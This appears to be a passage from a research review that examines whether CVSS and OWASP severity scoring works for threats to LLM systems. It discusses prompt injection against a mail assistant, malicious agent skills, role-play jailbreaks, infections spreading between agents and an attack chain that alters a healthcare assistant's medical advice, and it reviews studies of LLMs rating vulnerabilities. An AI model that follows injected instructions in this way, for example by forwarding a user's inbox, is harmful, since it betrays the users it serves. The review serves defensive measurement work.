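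The design also limited CVSS because the prompt told the model to use Network for Attack Vector and Low for Attack Complexity every time. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found Attack Complexity to be the most useful CVSS metric for telling attacks apart.

A malicious skill is also closer to malware than to a vulnerability. CVSS rates flaws that somebody could exploit, but a malicious skill is itself the attack. One desktop-control skill scored 10.0 with Exploit Maturity set to Attacked, although the model had only read the skill's files and could not observe attacks.

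### One set of threats, two severity labels

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on threats to LLM systems and defences against them, then scored 52 threats with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating. The two systems gave the same severity label to 29 threats. OWASP's label was higher for 17 and lower for six. Six threats were critical under OWASP and none under CVSS.

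| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP Risk Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution through a prompt | 8.3 (High) | Critical |
| Jailbreak through role play | 7.6 (High) | High |
| Infection that spreads between agents | 7.5 (High) | Critical |
| Multi-stage exploit of an LLM application | 7.5 (High) | Critical |
| Running up the victim's bill for a paid service | 6.9 (Medium) | Critical |

The second and third rows raise doubts about whether CVSS is valid for unauthorised actions. Persuading a chatbot to play a forbidden role scores slightly higher than an infection that passes from one agent to another. The infection has a larger impact sub-score, but it loses points because it needs user interaction and has High complexity. OWASP's system has no metric for user interaction, but it includes the attacker's motive and whether anyone can trace the attack, both of which raise the infection's rating.

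OWASP's labels can also be inconsistent with the values behind them. Likelihood and impact each fall into a band, and the two bands determine the label. Moia and colleagues also multiplied the two values to compare the threats. One threat with a product of 33.1 was labelled Medium, while another with 24.4 was labelled High.

One team assigned all the scores and describes them as its own interpretation. Because there was only one team, the study does not test reliability, and it has no data on harm to show which label was right. Disagreement between two systems does not make either unreliable, because they may measure different things. A flaw can have a high CVSS score and a low EPSS score without either being wrong. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, a 2025 comparison, covers this kind of disagreement in ordinary software.

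### Borrowing scores for the steps of an attack

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argued that attacks look alike only when researchers score them in isolation, which is a possible reply to Mansour Bahar and Wazan. They instead scored whole sequences of steps against a hypothetical healthcare assistant. For each step, they found a similar published CVE and used the part of its CVSS vector that describes how hard the attack is.

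To inject instructions into this assistant, an attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model and then get the model to comply. Nagaraja and Bahsi combined the steps as follows:

1. There are five ways to gain control, such as hijacking a user's computer. The attacker would choose the easiest, which has an exploitability of 3.89.
2. Getting the model to comply also has an exploitability of 3.89.
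3. The whole sequence is only as easy as its hardest step, so it keeps the value 3.89.
4. The goal is to alter medical advice, which they rate as High integrity impact. This adds 3.60 and gives a score of 7.5.

Many other sequences also scored about 7.5, including some that leaked records or blocked access to them, so the method did not solve the problem of similar scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the similarity to their own choices, since most of the attacks start from the internet without obstacles and each goal has exactly one High impact. They consider the change in exploitability after adding a defence more useful than the score. Protecting every route to the model lowers exploitability to 1.62, which would reduce the score to 5.3. Protecting only the model's handling of prompts lowers exploitability to 2.22, which would reduce the score to 5.9.

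These reductions would mislead the owner of the mail assistant. The defences that produce the 5.3 score include stronger login checks and encrypted connections, and neither would stop a stranger from sending an email. The assistant normally reads such messages, so the attacker does not need to take control of anything first.

Treating a sequence as no harder than its hardest step also ignores how each additional uncertain step lowers the chance of success. If two independent steps each worked half the time, both would work only a quarter of the time. Borrowed ratings also carry over any mistake in the original CVE. Where several CVEs resembled a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the most exploitable one, which pushes scores upwards.

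### Do raters agree?

The main evidence about human raters comes from ordinary software. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Wunder and colleagues asked people to rate the same vulnerabilities again, 68% changed their CVSS ratings. Attack Vector and Privileges Required were especially prone to error. Both metrics are also difficult to rate for LLM applications, because the attacker's text may arrive in a downloaded file and the assistant uses somebody else's permissions. The 68% figure does not measure how far the scores moved, since a slight change to one metric counts the same as a change to the whole vector.

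Jafarikhah and colleagues tested whether language models could do better. Six models read the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs, without the identifiers that might have let them recall the published ratings. GPT-5 did best on most metrics:

| Metric | GPT-5 matches the published rating | Always choosing the commonest rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
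| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% |

For Attack Complexity, the model was barely better than a rule that always answered Low. At an average accuracy of 79% per metric, a model would get all eight metrics in a vector right only 15% of the time if its errors were independent (0.79⁸). They are probably not independent, so the real share may be higher.

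The models often misjudged the same CVEs, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute this to CVE descriptions that leave out necessary details. Shared errors weaken the case for averaging three models, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan did, because averaging cannot remove an error that all three make.

The models agreed less on agent skills. On the labelled set of skills, the detection rate ranged from 35% with Mixtral-8x7B to 95% with Qwen2.5-32B, and average SARS scores ranged from 1.74 to 5.57 across models. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend combining several models. They also report no false alarms and a precision of 0.96, which cannot both be true, because that precision with 78 correct detections would mean about three false alarms.

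### How the wording of a report raises its score

The person who reports a flaw often has a financial reason to make it sound serious. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, studied how this affects language models that assign scores. They gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform, and compared the models' scores with the CVSS scores that suppliers and researchers had agreed. Most of the reports describe ordinary software flaws, not injected instructions.

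With the best prompt, the models chose the right severity band for 49.6% of reports. Always choosing Medium would have been right for 39.2%. Further training on similar reports raised the best result to 56.3%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports they tested on, so that figure is probably too high.

The errors were mostly in one direction. Every model overestimated at least 45% of the reports, whatever the prompt. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues identify three causes:

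- **Possible damage treated as proven.** One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what this might lead to. The agreed score had no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable rating chose High.
- **Serious damage treated as a change of scope.** FIRST's example of a Microsoft Word flaw has unchanged scope, because Word and the files it damages are under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed.
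- **Missing details treated as the worst case.** If a report did not explain how an attacker would reach the faulty code, the models tended to assume the easiest route.

The same mistakes could affect scores for agents. A model that gets the Word example wrong would probably also mark scope as changed when a coding agent deletes its user's files, which would raise the version 3.1 score from 7.5 to 8.6. A report that the mail assistant "could" forward the whole inbox might lead to a High confidentiality rating.

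That last rating might be correct, however, because the reasonable worst case for an assistant that can read and forward mail probably includes a leak. So some of the models' supposed errors may be defensible, and Feng and colleagues accept that the agreed scores are partly subjective.

A flaw's score can depend heavily on who rates it and how the report is worded. One report describes a website that lets users change their email address without entering a password. Huntr published a score of 8.1 for this flaw and NVD published 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 6.1 after reading the original report, because it assumed the attacker could go on to take over the account. Feng and colleagues then had a model rewrite the report to separate what the reporter had observed from what the reporter claimed, and the score fell to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that nobody had claimed an account takeover,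 led to a score of 2.4.

Most of the eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. The newer Claude model calculated its scores correctly from the vectors but still inferred a takeover that the reporter had not claimed, so better arithmetic does not resolve disagreements about which consequences to count.

### The missing study

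The studies differ in what they cover and in who assigned the ratings:

| Study | What the scores describe | Who assigned them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mansour Bahar and Wazan | Attacks on language models | Three language models, with the authors checking |
| Hossain and colleagues | Agent skills | Language models |
| Moia and colleagues | Threats to LLM systems | The authors |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | A hypothetical healthcare assistant | The authors, using published CVEs |
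| Wunder and colleagues | Ordinary software | People |
| Jafarikhah and colleagues | Ordinary software | Six language models |
| Feng and colleagues | Mostly ordinary software flaws | Eight language models |

None of the four studies of LLM systems had several trained people score the same flaws independently, and none compared scores with later harm. Feng and colleagues point out that even for conventional bug reports, no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about the same report.

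A better study would have several trained analysts independently score the same set of unauthorised-action flaws, given the same list of tools and permissions, then score some of the flaws again months later. Suppliers of hosted assistants would probably have to provide the flaws, because public records contain so few whose main harm is a sent message or a purchase.

The researchers would have to correct for agreement by chance. If 84% of flaws have Low complexity, two analysts who chose answers at random in that proportion would agree 73% of the time. Agreement of 90% would be only 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

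Measuring harm is harder, because scores influence how quickly people fix flaws. Suppose flaw A costs its victims $100,000 a month and scores 9, so the supplier fixes it in three days. Flaw B costs $20,000 a month and scores 5, so it stays open for 60 days. Total losses are $10,000 for A and $40,000 for B, which wrongly suggests that B should have scored higher. Researchers should instead compare losses per day of exposure, which are about $3,300 for A and $670 for B.

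Researchers would also need to measure the damage from each successful attack, because a flaw that nobody exploits causes no loss, however severe it is. Useful measures would include the money lost, the number of people affected and the time needed to undo the action. Suppliers' logs could show which tools an assistant called, but researchers would have to ask victims what happened next.

If the results showed that the analysts disagreed mainly about integrity or about where the vulnerable system ends, clearer definitions and worked examples might be enough to fix this. If the analysts agreed but their scores did not match the harm, the scoring system would need new metrics, perhaps for financial loss or for whether anyone can reverse the action.
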